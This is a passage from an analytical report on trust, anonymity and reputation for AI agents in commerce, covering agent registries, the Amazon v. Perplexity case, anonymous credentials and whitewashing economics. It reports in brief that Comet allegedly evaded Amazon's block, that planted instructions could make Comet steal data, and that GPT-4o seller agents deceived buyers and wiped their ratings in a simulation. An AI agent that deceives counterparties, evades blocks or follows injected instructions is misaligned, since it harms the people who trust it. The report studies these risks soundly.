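| Debugging tasks | 500, with 92% success | 50, with 88% success |
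| Security audits | 10, checked by automated scanners | 30, with 85% success, checked by experts |

A single score would probably favour α, but the cards favour β because debugging does not count towards an audit and an expert's review counts for more than a scan. The customer could still hire α, but might demand a larger deposit. A new agent has no cards, so it might have to start with small jobs or offer a higher stake. Chishti and colleagues present this as a framework and leave open how to measure the strength of a check.

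Credentials and public reviews have different weaknesses. A hotel that chooses which credentials to show can leave out the unflattering ones. It cannot hide a bad review in a public registry, but it may have no way to show that the reviewer ever stayed there.

### What people are using

ERC-8004 went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Xiong and colleagues counted everything in the registries up to 13 May:

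| Blockchain | Registered agents | Reviews | Agents with a valid file that lists a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3,058 | 3% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 29,444 | 4% |
| Base | 50,985 | 122,798 | 15% |
| Total | 173,473 | 155,300 | |

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that more than 550,000 agents had identities in blockchain markets by October, and that there were more than 160 million x402 payments in the year before June 2026.

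These totals exaggerate the number of working agents. ASPERN, an analytics site that keeps a running count of ERC-8004 registrations, lists 620,765 on its *Counterparty check* page and 941,317 on its *Overview* page. But the number with a readable description is almost the same on both pages, 201,488 and 203,619. ASPERN has also recorded payments from 572,437 addresses but could link only 1,080 of them to an agent it could name. Some of the other addresses may belong to agents too, but the number of payments is weak evidence of how often agents hire each other.

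The stronger forms of protection are much less developed. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on any of the three blockchains in May. In July, 0G Labs (2026) announced that ERC-8004 was running on its network, again with only the identity and reputation registries. Chain.Love warns that the validation part of the standard is still under revision. ERC-8183 is a draft. AgentBond and the software connecting AgentChain to ERC-8004 were running on test networks when their developers described them.

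## The view that agents may act without revealing who is behind them

Supporters of this view think an agent should usually be free to withhold its user's identity. With €220 in escrow, the hotel's owner can safely hold a room for a guest whose name he doesn't know, and supporters think many other dealings could work the same way. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, argues that an agent is its user's tool and doesn't owe websites any identification of its own. Privacy engineers and civil-liberties groups worry more about what identification would expose. Many of them accept that websites need protection from abuse, but think this is possible without websites learning who anyone is.

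### The agent as part of the browser

Suppose Ana tells the agent built into her browser to fill in a hotel's booking form. The agent clicks the buttons she would have clicked, and the requests come from her own computer. Perplexity argues that such an assistant has the same permissions as she does, so a website should not be able to tell the two apart. Engineers call a browser a "user agent," and the company says in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon and Perplexity are fighting over the future of AI shopping* that "user agents are exactly that: agents of the user."

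Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a blog post by a former Mozilla engineer, gives a fuller version of the argument. People already use browsers to block advertisements, translate pages and change hard-to-read type without asking the website first. Many searches on Amazon return products whose sellers paid for a high position, and an agent could ignore these and rank products by what its user wants. If a website's terms can require agents to identify themselves, the same reasoning would let the website forbid ad blockers and sue the companies that make them.

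The post also defends sending Chrome's name. Chrome's own user agent string mentions Mozilla and Safari, because websites used to disable features for browsers they didn't recognise. Vivaldi and Brave, two smaller browsers, often send Chrome's string for the same reason. Agents have an even stronger motive, because many websites in Chen and colleagues' test refused a visitor that used an AI agent's name. But the comparison is weaker when a website has deliberately blocked an agent, since Vivaldi mostly wants to avoid a website's mistakes. Amazon accuses Perplexity of evading a deliberate decision.

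### Amazon's case against Comet

The dispute began in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Moez Kaba (2025), writing on Amazon's behalf in *Demand to Cease and Desist*, said that Perplexity had agreed to stop. Comet, which came out the following year, works through customers' own accounts. Amazon noticed it in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify the agent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon says in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered Comet's user agent string to avoid the block.

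Kaba's letter gives three reasons why Amazon wants to know when an agent is shopping:

- Amazon cannot manage security risks from software it can't recognise, and researchers had shown that planted instructions could make Comet steal data.
- Comet may not choose the best price or delivery method, and it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery that is already on its way.
- Amazon wants Perplexity to respect its decisions about what agents may do in its store.

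In a separate statement quoted by Engadget, Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps that take orders for restaurants, and said it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to leave Amazon out of Comet. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The case has so far depended on who "accessed" Amazon's computers. As Judge Milan Smith (2026) explains in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Comet takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for the browser to carry out, and never contact Amazon directly.

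Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and card number without Apple being considered a visitor to the shop. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click, and that Perplexity's servers direct Comet. Amazon relied on a 2016 ruling against Power Ventures, a company that kept having messages sent through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. According to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested another comparison at the appeal hearing in June, in which the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity goes in.

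The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026, though it had indicated the decision was close. It found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's, and barred Comet from the store. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended that order during the appeal and set it aside on 4 August.

Smith's opinion treats the assistant as a tool and the user as the person who accesses Amazon. The law punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorization, and that word doesn't cover software. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make Comet's users accomplices to a crime. It thought Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. For instance, only one of the security problems Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon.

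The ruling is narrow because it concerns a temporary order, one meaning of "access" and the evidence then before the court. Smith says Perplexity might still be liable on other grounds and Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. He also leaves open whether a company could control an agent so closely that the company itself gains entry.

*Educated Guesswork* shows why that last question is hard. Amazon's lawyer argued that the user could not be the only one doing the shopping, because it would stop if someone cut the connection to Perplexity. But Perplexity could put a smaller model on the user's computer, and the shopping would continue without the connection. A company could also send an agentic browser commands that its user never asked for. The traffic would still come from the user's computer, but it would be misleading to call the browser the user's tool. The answer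 depends on who directs the agent, and Amazon can't tell that from the requests it receives.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies more on contract law, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Evidence about those servers could matter a good deal, given what Smith left open.

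Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, the evening before. Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords but cannot see them. Muse's users now see a notice that using an unauthorized agent breaches conditions they agreed to as Amazon customers.

Perplexity has won the argument, for now and under these laws, that Comet's user is the one who visits the store, but this does not give it a right to stay unrecognised. Amazon may still try to detect and block agents, and a court could still decide that a customer who agreed to Amazon's terms promised to use only software that identifies itself.

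### What an agent's requests give away

The privacy argument doesn't depend on whether an agent is a tool. Flanagan asks how much someone could learn by watching the agents that help a person manage a disability, look for affordable housing or work out whether they can retire. Ordinary web tracking might show that a person visited several airlines' websites. A single flight request from an agent might reveal that the person has a medical condition the airline needs to accommodate, how much they will spend, and that they are going to a job interview they want to keep from their employer.

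No airline needs all of this, and each company involved may see only part of it. Flanagan worries most that shared identifiers would let services combine the parts. If Ana's assistant presents the same identifier to an airline, a clinic and a recruitment website, anyone who obtains their records can match them. She points out that websites can learn that a visitor is an agent without learning whose it is, but the information that services exchange to trust the agent may well reveal its user.

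This complicates several proposals described earlier. The dozen hotels in Porto could recognise one misbehaving instance only because they all saw the same identifier. An open review registry would make the connections public, even if it listed Ana's assistant by number.

Some people also have good reasons not to identify themselves to the websites they visit. In *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute supported Perplexity because journalists and researchers use similar automated tools. Researchers in an earlier case wanted to study race and gender discrimination on housing and job websites. A website that recognised their software could treat it better than it treats real applicants, or block it. The brief cites researchers whose accounts Facebook disabled while they were studying misinformation on the platform.

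### Tokens that don't identify their holder

Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) argues that websites care mostly about how a visitor behaves, since they want some bots and don't want some people. The post recommends signed requests for large crawlers, whose operators have little need for privacy, but would give an assistant that books concert tickets the same anonymity as a person who books them by hand. Cloudflare's hashed user identifier, which came out six months later, works against that anonymity by giving each account behind a shared agent a lasting label.

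The alternative is anonymous credentials, such as those in Privacy Pass, an existing standard. An attester checks something about the visitor, an issuer signs a token, the visitor's software holds it, and a website accepts or rejects it. The issuer must sign the token without seeing it, or it could recognise the token later. One way to do this is with a blind signature. The issuer publishes two numbers, *N* and *e*, and keeps a third, *d*, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power *e*, then raising the result to the power *d*, gives back the original number. All the arithmetic is "mod *N*", which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*.

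1. Ana's assistant picks a random number *m*, which will become the token, and another random number *r* to hide it. It sends the issuer *b* = *m* × *r*^*e* mod *N*.
2. The issuer checks Ana in whatever way it requires, perhaps by confirming that she has a paid-up account. It then signs *b* by calculating *b*^*d* mod *N*, which equals *m*^*d* × *r* mod *N*.
3. The assistant divides by *r*. This leaves *s* = *m*^*d* mod *N*, a valid signature on a number that the issuer has never seen.
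4. Later, the assistant gives the hotel *m* and *s*. The hotel checks that *s*^*e* mod *N* equals *m*.
5. The hotel records *m* and refuses to accept it again.

With toy values of *N* = 33, *e* = 3 and *d* = 7, suppose the assistant picks *m* = 5 and *r* = 2. The issuer receives 7 and returns 28. The assistant halves this to get 14, and the hotel confirms that 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. Even if the issuer and the hotel share what they saw, they can't match the issuer's pair (7 and 28) to the hotel's (5 and 14), because for any request the issuer had signed, some value of *r* would connect it with the hotel's pair. Real systems use numbers more than 600 digits long and sign a scrambled version of *m*, so that nobody can start with an invented signature and work backwards.

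The hotel learns only that this issuer approved someone. That is enough to limit abuse if the issuer gives each customer, say, ten tokens a day. Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens daily, mainly for services that hide their users' network addresses, so the method works at scale.

Single-use tokens have some practical drawbacks. An agent that makes 40 requests may need 40 tokens. If the issuer gives an agent 100 tokens and the agent misbehaves after using two, nobody can cancel the other 98. Cloudflare is helping to develop two replacements.

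With an Anonymous Rate-Limit Credential, the assistant contacts the issuer once and receives a credential tied to a secret number *k*. If the hotel allows five requests a day, each request carries a tag

*t* = F(*k*, hotel and date, *i*),

where *i* is a whole number from 1 to 5 and F is a function whose results look random to anyone without *k*. The assistant adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here it shows that the issuer signed *k* and that *i* is in the permitted range. The hotel cannot tell that five different tags came from the same assistant. A sixth request would have to reuse a value of *i*, and the repeated tag would give it away.

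An Anonymous Credit Token works much like a prepaid card with a hidden balance. An AI assistant spends some credits on each visit to a website and receives a new token for the remainder. The website could penalize bad conduct by returning fewer credits, without keeping a record under the visitor's name.

The mathematics protects only the token, and Cloudflare warns that a website might still connect visits through network addresses, cookies, accounts or timing. The request itself can also reveal a lot about Ana, even if her assistant hides her name, when it asks for a room near a particular clinic on the morning of her appointment.

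### One credential for each person

A limit of five requests per credential is of little use if one person can collect a thousand credentials. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes credentials that prove a distinct human is behind an account. An issuer, such as a government, would check that each applicant is a real person who has not already enrolled with it, then give them a single credential. The issuer could check identity documents, meet people face to face or use biometrics such as an iris scan.

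The person's device holds a secret *k*, much as before. When Ana opens an account with the hotel, her device calculates a pseudonym from *k* and the hotel's web address, and proves that *k* belongs to someone who has enrolled. She gets the same pseudonym on each visit, so the hotel can recognise, limit or ban her. Another hotel sees a different pseudonym, and the two hotels can't link the pseudonyms. The issuer can't see where she uses her credential. Hadfield and colleagues' registered identifiers would also differ between counterparties, but a registry could trace them to a person.

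Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use these credentials to vouch for agents too. Ana's phone might sign a statement that her assistant acts for her pseudonym at this hotel until midnight. The owner would learn that one enrolled person had authorized the agent, but not who she is or whether she wanted this particular room. If Ana sent fifty agents, all of them would have to use the same pseudonym, so the owner could still stop her from holding more than two unpaid rooms.

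### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes a trilemma: a system for controlling access can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three.

| Combination | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised and anonymous | Most of today's web | A blocked visitor can return with a new account |
| Decentralised and accountable | Logging in with an outside account | A third party learns what the user does |
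| Anonymous and accountable | No widely used system for visitors | Someone has to set rules and enforce them |

This is a good description of existing systems, but Cloudflare does not prove that it must always hold. One counterexample is the rate-limiting nullifier, a scheme built by Ethereum developers. Anyone can join by paying a deposit tied to a secret number *a*. In the simplest form, each member may send one message an hour. Each message must carry a point (*x*, *y*) on the line *y* = *a* + *bx*, where *x* is computed from the text of the message and *b* from *a* and the current hour. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the point is correct and that *a* belongs to some member.

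One point reveals nothing about *a*, because lines with every possible starting value pass through it. Two points determine the line, so if a member's messages contain (1, 10) and (3, 16), anyone can work out that *b* = 3 and *a* = 7, and whoever knows *a* can take the deposit. Members who break the rule can therefore be penalized even though no authority approves them and nobody learns their names.

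However, a rich attacker could pay many deposits, and the scheme punishes only misconduct that a computer can detect from the messages themselves, such as sending too many requests. To settle whether Ana turned up in Porto, somebody has to hear the evidence and have the power to impose a penalty, which brings back either a central authority or a choice among many judges. The trilemma therefore seems overstated for simple limits on use but about right for ordinary commercial disputes.

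Cloudflare thinks the open web must stay decentralised, and wants many competing credential issuers with no single gatekeeper. It admits that nobody yet fully knows how to build this. More issuers also mean looser limits on requests. If a hotel's website allows five requests per credential and accepts credentials from four issuers, someone who enrols with all four can make twenty requests.

### Renting, exclusion and the power of issuers

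People can also sell access to their credentials. With a limit of two unpaid rooms per person, a fraudster who wanted to tie up all twelve of the hotel's rooms would need to rent six people's credentials, which would cost him €30 at €5 each. Supporters can reply that this is more than the attack costs with a script today, and that the cost grows with every hotel he attacks. Credentials could also expire quickly, or require a fresh face or fingerprint check before use.

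Agents make these remedies less convenient. Ana wants her assistant to work while she is asleep, so she can't keep touching a fingerprint reader. The hotel also can't distinguish a woman who authorizes an assistant to book her holiday from one who has rented her credential to a fraudster, because in both cases an enrolled person has let software act for her. Theft is also harder to detect, because an issuer that can't see where people use their credentials won't notice a sudden burst of activity in another country.

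Other people may be unable to enrol at all because they lack identity documents, live far from an enrolment office or refuse an iris scan. Cloudflare's examples are a token that only newer devices can obtain and one that requires an Apple or Google account. It proposes testing any new method by asking whether someone anywhere in the world could still build their own device and browser and use the web with them. Adler and colleagues also treat fair access as a central difficulty. Issuers could offer several ways to enrol, and websites could accept several kinds of credential, but every extra option gives a cheat another chance to enrol twice.

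Issuers would have considerable power even if they could not track anyone. An issuer could refuse Ana a credential or decline to renew it, and she might lose access to thousands of websites. It could also start to demand more of her, such as proof of nationality or age, because a system built to prove "I solved a puzzle" can prove those too. Cloudflare replies that websites already restrict access, and that a credential at least shows the user what a website is asking for, whereas fingerprinting happens out of sight. That is a fair point against fingerprinting, but it does less to answer the worry about issuers' power. Cloudflare also says new issuers find it hard to get started, because websites have no way to report whether an issuer's tokens came from well-behaved visitors.

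### When something goes wrong

An anonymous credential can stop a bad guest from returning, but it can't make her pay for the loss she caused. If a guest doesn't show up in Porto, the owner can ban her pseudonym but still loses €220. Escrow or a deposit would cover him, and for small, predictable losses either is probably better than requiring the guest's name.

Both work badly for losses much larger than any reasonable deposit. For example, a guest's agent might give false details for a conference group or leak the hotel's customer records. One compromise is to encrypt Ana's name so that an independent party, similar to the neutral party in Hadfield and colleagues' plan, can decrypt it under a court order. Her anonymity would then depend on that party resisting hackers, bribes and improper demands from governments.

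The hotel example also shows that identification can wait. The owner can tell Ana's assistant which rooms are free without knowing her name. To hold a room, he needs a deposit or a limit on unpaid bookings. He will ask for her passport when she checks in, after she has chosen his hotel. The hotels she turned down never need to know that she was travelling.

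## Can reputation restrain an agent that can start again under a new name?

Suppose a swindler lists a hotel in Porto that doesn't exist, takes €220 in advance from a guest and receives a furious review. An hour later he registers a new agent with a clean record. Supporters of open reputation think he loses more than it seems, because the old name could have brought in bookings for years and careful guests will avoid a new one without reviews. Critics reply that registering again costs almost nothing, that some guests will always book with a newcomer, and that the swindler can repeat the trick as often as he likes.

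The two sides disagree about how much it costs to whitewash, or escape a bad reputation by taking a new name. The registration fee is a small part of the cost. Most of it is the income a swindler loses while nobody trusts his new name, which depends on how others treat newcomers.

### What a clean start is worth

Suppose an agent earns a profit of 1 in each period of honest trade and can earn 5 at once by cheating. The discount factor is 0.95, which means that profit one period from now counts for 95% as much as profit today, perhaps because the business might fail in the meantime. Honest trade is then worth

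1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20.

If a cheat could never trade again, cheating would be worth only 5, and the agent would have every reason to stay honest. A replaceable name changes the sum:

| What the agent does | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays honest | 1/(1 − 0.95) | 20 |
| Cheats once and trades under a new name in the next period | 5 + 0.95 × 20 | 24 |
| Cheats once, and the new name earns nothing for its first five periods | 5 + 0.95⁶ × 20 | 19.7 |
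| Cheats once, trades again in the next period, but forfeits a deposit of 5 | 5 − 5 + 0.95 × 20 | 19 |

An agent that can re-enter instantly gains by cheating, and gains even more by cheating in every period, for a total value of 100. A wait of five periods is just long enough to make cheating unprofitable, since after a wait of four, cheating once would still be worth 20.5. Any deposit above 4 also works, if tying up the money costs nothing.

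Honest newcomers also have to wait. A new hotel that earns nothing for five periods is worth 15.5 instead of 20, so it loses 4.5 because of what other people might do. If it had to post a deposit instead, it would get the money back.

The wait also fails with impatient agents. If the discount factor is 0.8, honest trade is worth only 5, which the agent can get by cheating once, so no wait is long enough. The deposit still only has to exceed 4, the difference between what cheating and honesty earn in a single period.

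A waiting period based on time since registration is easy to avoid, because a swindler can register ten names today and let nine age while he uses the first.

### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names for free. In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs. After each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. If both players in a pair cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Each player can see everything done under the other's current name, but can't tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

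If names are permanent, players can deter cheating by refusing to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous period. When players can freely change their names, however, a cheater can return as a newcomer before being punished. The players could instead agree that everyone will stop cooperating for good after a single offence. This would deter cheating, but one typing error or one malicious player would end cooperation for everybody.

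A sturdier arrangement is what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Newcomers cooperate with established players, who cheat them some of the time. This happens just often enough that nobody wants to be a newcomer twice. The average profit per period is then

1 − α/(2 − α),

or about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave each period. Over a lifetime, each player loses about half of what one period of cooperation would have earned. The main theorem is that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes.

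Dues can disadvantage newcomers without cheating them outright. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a new buyer's cheque to clear but sent goods to established buyers at once, and card traders who expected newcomers to send their card first. A new hotel might have to lower its prices or accept payment only after checkout.

Suspicion can also drive honest people away. Friedman and Resnick describe an impostor who spent months in an online support group for parents of premature babies. The members then agreed to let a coordinator verify that they were real parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put off some newcomers.

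An entry fee would let players trust newcomers from the start, but a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poor honest players. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person a single pseudonym in each market, much like the personhood credentials described earlier. Players who accept one can't escape a bad record by changing names, so others can trust them immediately.

This theory partly supports both sides. Reputation can restrain agents that are free to change names, but only if the market puts newcomers at a disadvantage. To avoid that, the market needs deposits or someone who stops people from enrolling twice, and open registries such as ERC-8004 require neither.

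### When a better name makes cheating more tempting

In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains the same amount regardless of his reputation. Gatta and colleagues drop that assumption because guests entrust more money to a hotel with a good name. They describe reputation by its level, meaning how good the ratings are, and its maturity, meaning how much recent evidence supports them, so three perfect reviews give a high level but almost no maturity.

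In the numerical work, level and maturity both run from 0 to 1, and the agent's volume of business is √(level × maturity). An agent with perfect ratings (a level of 1) but a maturity of 0.04 therefore gets 20% of the business it would get at full maturity.

An honest agent keeps a fee, a fraction *f* of the money it handles. A cheat takes a larger fraction, θ, and starts again with a poor reputation. If ratings change slowly and the agent has no deposit at risk, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

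θ(1 − β) > *f*,

where β is the discount factor. This compares one theft with all the future fees on the same volume of business, which are worth *f*/(1 − β).

Gatta and colleagues set θ, the share of current volume that a cheat could take, at 0.7 and *f*, the fee rate, at 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.95, future fees are worth 1.2 times the current volume, which is more than the agent could take by cheating, so a better reputation gives it more reason to stay honest. If the discount factor is 0.9, the fees are worth only 0.6 times the volume, and a better reputation makes cheating more tempting.

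In the second case, their formula implies that cheating becomes worthwhile once an agent has more than about 45% of the maximum business. This figure includes their small cost of re-entry and assumes that the agent never recovers under its new name. A swindler would therefore behave well while his hotel was obscure and steal once it was popular. The hotel with the best record might be the one with the most to gain from robbing its guests.

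A stake reduces what the cheat can keep. With the same numbers, if locking up money costs 3% per period, a stake of about 8% of the business handled would make cheating unprofitable at every level of reputation. This is far below the 70% that the cheat could take, because cheating and staying honest pay nearly the same and the stake only has to cover the difference.

Stakes also have less obvious drawbacks. In the model, honest agents with larger stakes put less effort into quality, because each extra customer brings in less profit. For a busy agent, a larger stake can even increase the temptation to cheat if locking up the money is expensive enough. Gatta and colleagues find that the added temptation doesn't turn honest agents into cheats when ratings barely change, but they assume that the cost of the stake never exceeds the agent's fees. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents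 cheating.

They also solved the model numerically for ratings that change faster. Larger stakes and greater patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was worthwhile. With fast-changing ratings, the simple rule became less accurate, and the temptation to cheat could rise with reputation in one range and fall in another.

The most surprising result is that forcing a cheat to start again under a new name generally prevented more cheating than letting him keep the old name with a lower score. This is because a slow-moving average barely falls after one theft. A single theft after 9,999 good bookings still leaves a success rate of 99.99%. The swindler can keep his name if his score stays high and drop it if it doesn't. A reputation system therefore has to react sharply to proven fraud as well as make new names hard to obtain.

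These results come from assumed values, not measurements of real agents, so they show that a good reputation can fail to deter cheating but not how often this happens.

### What eBay buyers paid for a good name

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) measured how much buyers prefer an established name. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He sorted postcards into matched lots and randomly chose which lot of each pair to sell under his own name. He sold the other under one of seven new names, with the same descriptions, shipping and service.

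Across 198 pairs, 63% of the lots listed under the established name sold, compared with 56% of those listed under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1% more under the established name, though the plausible range runs from about zero to 18%. The researchers found no clear sign that the gap shrank as the new sellers collected positive comments. The most successful new seller had 17 by the end.

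The gap directly measures the dues newcomers paid, and it seems too small to deter theft. If it applied to hotel rooms, the swindler would lose about €18 on each €220 booking by using a new name. He would have to make more than twelve bookings before the discounts cost him as much as he had gained from one stolen payment. But these buyers were bidding on postcards with an average starting price of about $13, and they might be more careful when booking a hotel. eBay also pursued fraud separately, so its sellers risked more than a bad rating.

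Resnick and colleagues then bought lots from three of the new sellers and left one or two complaints that the goods weren't as described. In 35 further pairs, the complaints had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay, though a test of this size could miss a modest effect. A cheat with a short record may therefore not have needed a new name. Buyers did have good reason to pay attention to complaints. In earlier eBay data on sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings, 0.7% of sales by those with a clean record led to neutral or negative feedback, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier blemish.

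### Cheating in a market of AI agents

Ana's assistant can read every review before it books, so it might make better use of a record than eBay's buyers did. But the swindler's agent might also be quicker to abandon a damaged name.

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with ten selling agents and ten buying agents, all running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A good product cost $4 to make and sold for $8. A poor one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller could therefore make $6 by passing off a poor product as a good one, compared with $4 by selling a good one honestly. Buyers rated each purchase with a thumbs up or down. From a certain round on, sellers could wipe their ratings and re-enter the market.

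Sellers reset their ratings an average of 10.6 times in total per ten-round run, or about once per seller. The researchers also questioned the sellers separately. The model chose to reset 63% of the time when told that a seller had many bad reviews from past fraud, and it always chose to sell poor products when told that it was the final round. These questions spelled out the benefits of misbehaving, so the resets in the market itself are better evidence.

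However, the buyers had so much money that they bought everything on offer, so ratings affected neither sales nor prices, and a seller gained nothing by wiping them. The experiment shows that GPT-4o will abandon a name when the rules allow it, but not whether the prospect of losing customers would have kept it honest. Only about 13% of sales in this market were deceptive, even though lying was always the most profitable choice.

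In another version, sellers could back their claims with a stake called a warrant, which was $8 for a product advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor product could pay $1 to challenge the claim and take the stake. Deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, and both sellers' profits and buyers' gains rose.

That result is encouraging for deposits, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The stake influenced the model without making dishonesty unprofitable, because the warrant was optional and a seller could still lie without one and keep the full $6. Other changes had effects just as large. When Lei and colleagues gave sellers messages about rising fees, a price war or debts, sellers in the market without warrants made fewer than 10 deceptive sales per run. The study also used only one model and ran each version five times, so it is hard to know how much of the warrant's effect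 would hold elsewhere.

A swindler can also try to avoid a newcomer's disadvantages by making a new name look established. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market from Microsoft, lets researchers test whether fake credentials, psychological persuasion, prompt injection or the order in which offers appear can distort agents' purchases. If Ana's assistant believes in an invented tourism award, the swindler's second hotel can charge full price on its first day. If the assistant takes whichever offer comes first, a good record helps a hotel very little.

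### When the name stays and the agent changes

An agent's record can be misleading even if the agent keeps its name. The record is evidence of both the agent's competence and its owner's incentive to behave well. Suppose a hotel in Porto replaces the model behind its booking agent, and the new model misreads the cancellation rules. The old reviews no longer show how competent the agent is, but the owner still wants guests next year, so he has as much reason to honour bookings as before.

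Guests' agents should therefore give ratings for accuracy less weight after a change of model, but keep a history of unpaid refunds attached to the owner. Hsu and colleagues already distinguish between changes that cancel an agent's certificate, changes that require partial retesting and changes that have no effect. Reviews could record the model's version to allow the same distinction, though the operator would usually have to supply the version.

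Chishti and colleagues propose giving recent work more weight, which helps when an agent gets worse gradually. It gives little protection when an agent's model is replaced overnight, because at first the old model will have done all the recent work. They also suggest demonstration tasks for agents with no record. The hotel's agent could repeat such tasks after each change of model. This would retest its competence, but a swindler's agent could also pass.

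Many agents can also change at once. If a thousand hotels use one company's booking software, an update could introduce the same fault at all of them. Ana's assistant might see a thousand separate good records and conclude that the risk is small. Hsu and colleagues deal with this by linking each agent's certificate to one for the platform it runs on. If the platform's certificate fails, so do the certificates of all the agents running on it.

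Selling a name is more dangerous, because the new owner may have different plans as well as different software. In the worked example with a five-period wait, an established name is worth 20 and a new one 15.5, so an established name should sell for about 4.5. A cheat who bought one would avoid the wait but pay as much as the wait would have lost him. Cheating once would therefore still be worth 19.7, less than the 20 he would get by keeping his original name. A market in names does no harm if everyone has the same opportunities and names sell for what they are worth.

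Neither condition is likely to hold. Cheating and then buying a replacement is profitable at any price below about 4.2, and an owner leaving the business in a hurry might accept such a price. A swindler who plans to take advance payments from twenty guests could also outbid every honest buyer.

Banning the sale of names would also leave an owner who is about to retire with little reason to protect his, because he couldn't sell it. Lei and colleagues cite a study in which eBay sellers' negative feedback rose by 44% before they left. According to Friedman and Resnick, the economist Steven Tadelis showed that the chance to sell a name privately can keep its owner honest until he retires.

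Ana's assistant could give less weight to reviews from before a sale, if the registry shows the date of the sale. But the owner could hand over his private key or sell the company that holds the name, and the registry would show no change.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Researchers could measure most of what the two sides disagree about. They would need a market in which buyers have limited money, so that a bad record costs a seller customers. Sellers should not know which round will be the last. The researchers could then run the same market under several rules:

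- each operator gets one permanent name;
- new names are free;
- new names are free, but each seller must post a deposit;
- new names are free, and owners can sell established ones.

The sellers should run on current models from several developers, since GPT-4o's behaviour may be a poor guide to theirs. At least some runs should involve real goods and money, because an agent might behave better in an obvious simulation than in a real market. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research showing that advanced models can detect when someone is evaluating them.

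The main measurements would be how much buyers lose to fraud for every €100 they spend and how much honest newcomers earn in their first few months. Supporters of open reputation would have a strong case if free names led to little more fraud than permanent ones and newcomers still earned a reasonable living. If fraud rose sharply, or buyers avoided it only by refusing to deal with newcomers, the critics' case would be strong. Comparing markets with and without deposits would also show how many small honest sellers a deposit keeps out.

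Parts of this are feasible. Lei and colleagues plan a version of their market in which buyers' money is scarce, and *Magentic Marketplace* already includes fake credentials. A booking site could run a real trial by randomly varying the deposit it asks of new hotels, then comparing how many guests arrived to find no room and how many hotels never finished signing up.

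## Can an open system stop one party from posing as many?

A waiting period or a deposit can restrain a swindler who uses one name at a time. But he can also use fifty at once, one for a fake hotel in Porto and forty-nine for invented guests who praise it. Ana's assistant then has to guess how many people are behind the fifty names. Critics of open registries think this is impossible unless someone checks identities. Supporters reply that the number of people doesn't matter, as long as forty-nine invented guests have no more influence than one.

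### Why strangers cannot prove that they are different people

The critics' case goes back to Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which set out the problem formally. In its model, participants know each other only through messages, with no faces, buildings or dedicated cables to tell them apart. In other ways the model network is easier to defend than the internet, because, for example, every message arrives and nobody can break the encryption. An attack that succeeds there should therefore succeed on a real network too.

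Without a trusted agency, Ana's assistant can find out whether two reviewers are different parties only by testing them itself or by relying on other participants.

A test of whether two names belong to different parties has to demand something that one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the same minute. But each puzzle must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, perhaps an agent on an old phone, to solve in time. If a cheater's server is 100 times as fast as the phone, it can solve 100 puzzles in that minute, and the cheater can pass as 100 participants. In general, a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant can pass as ρ participants.

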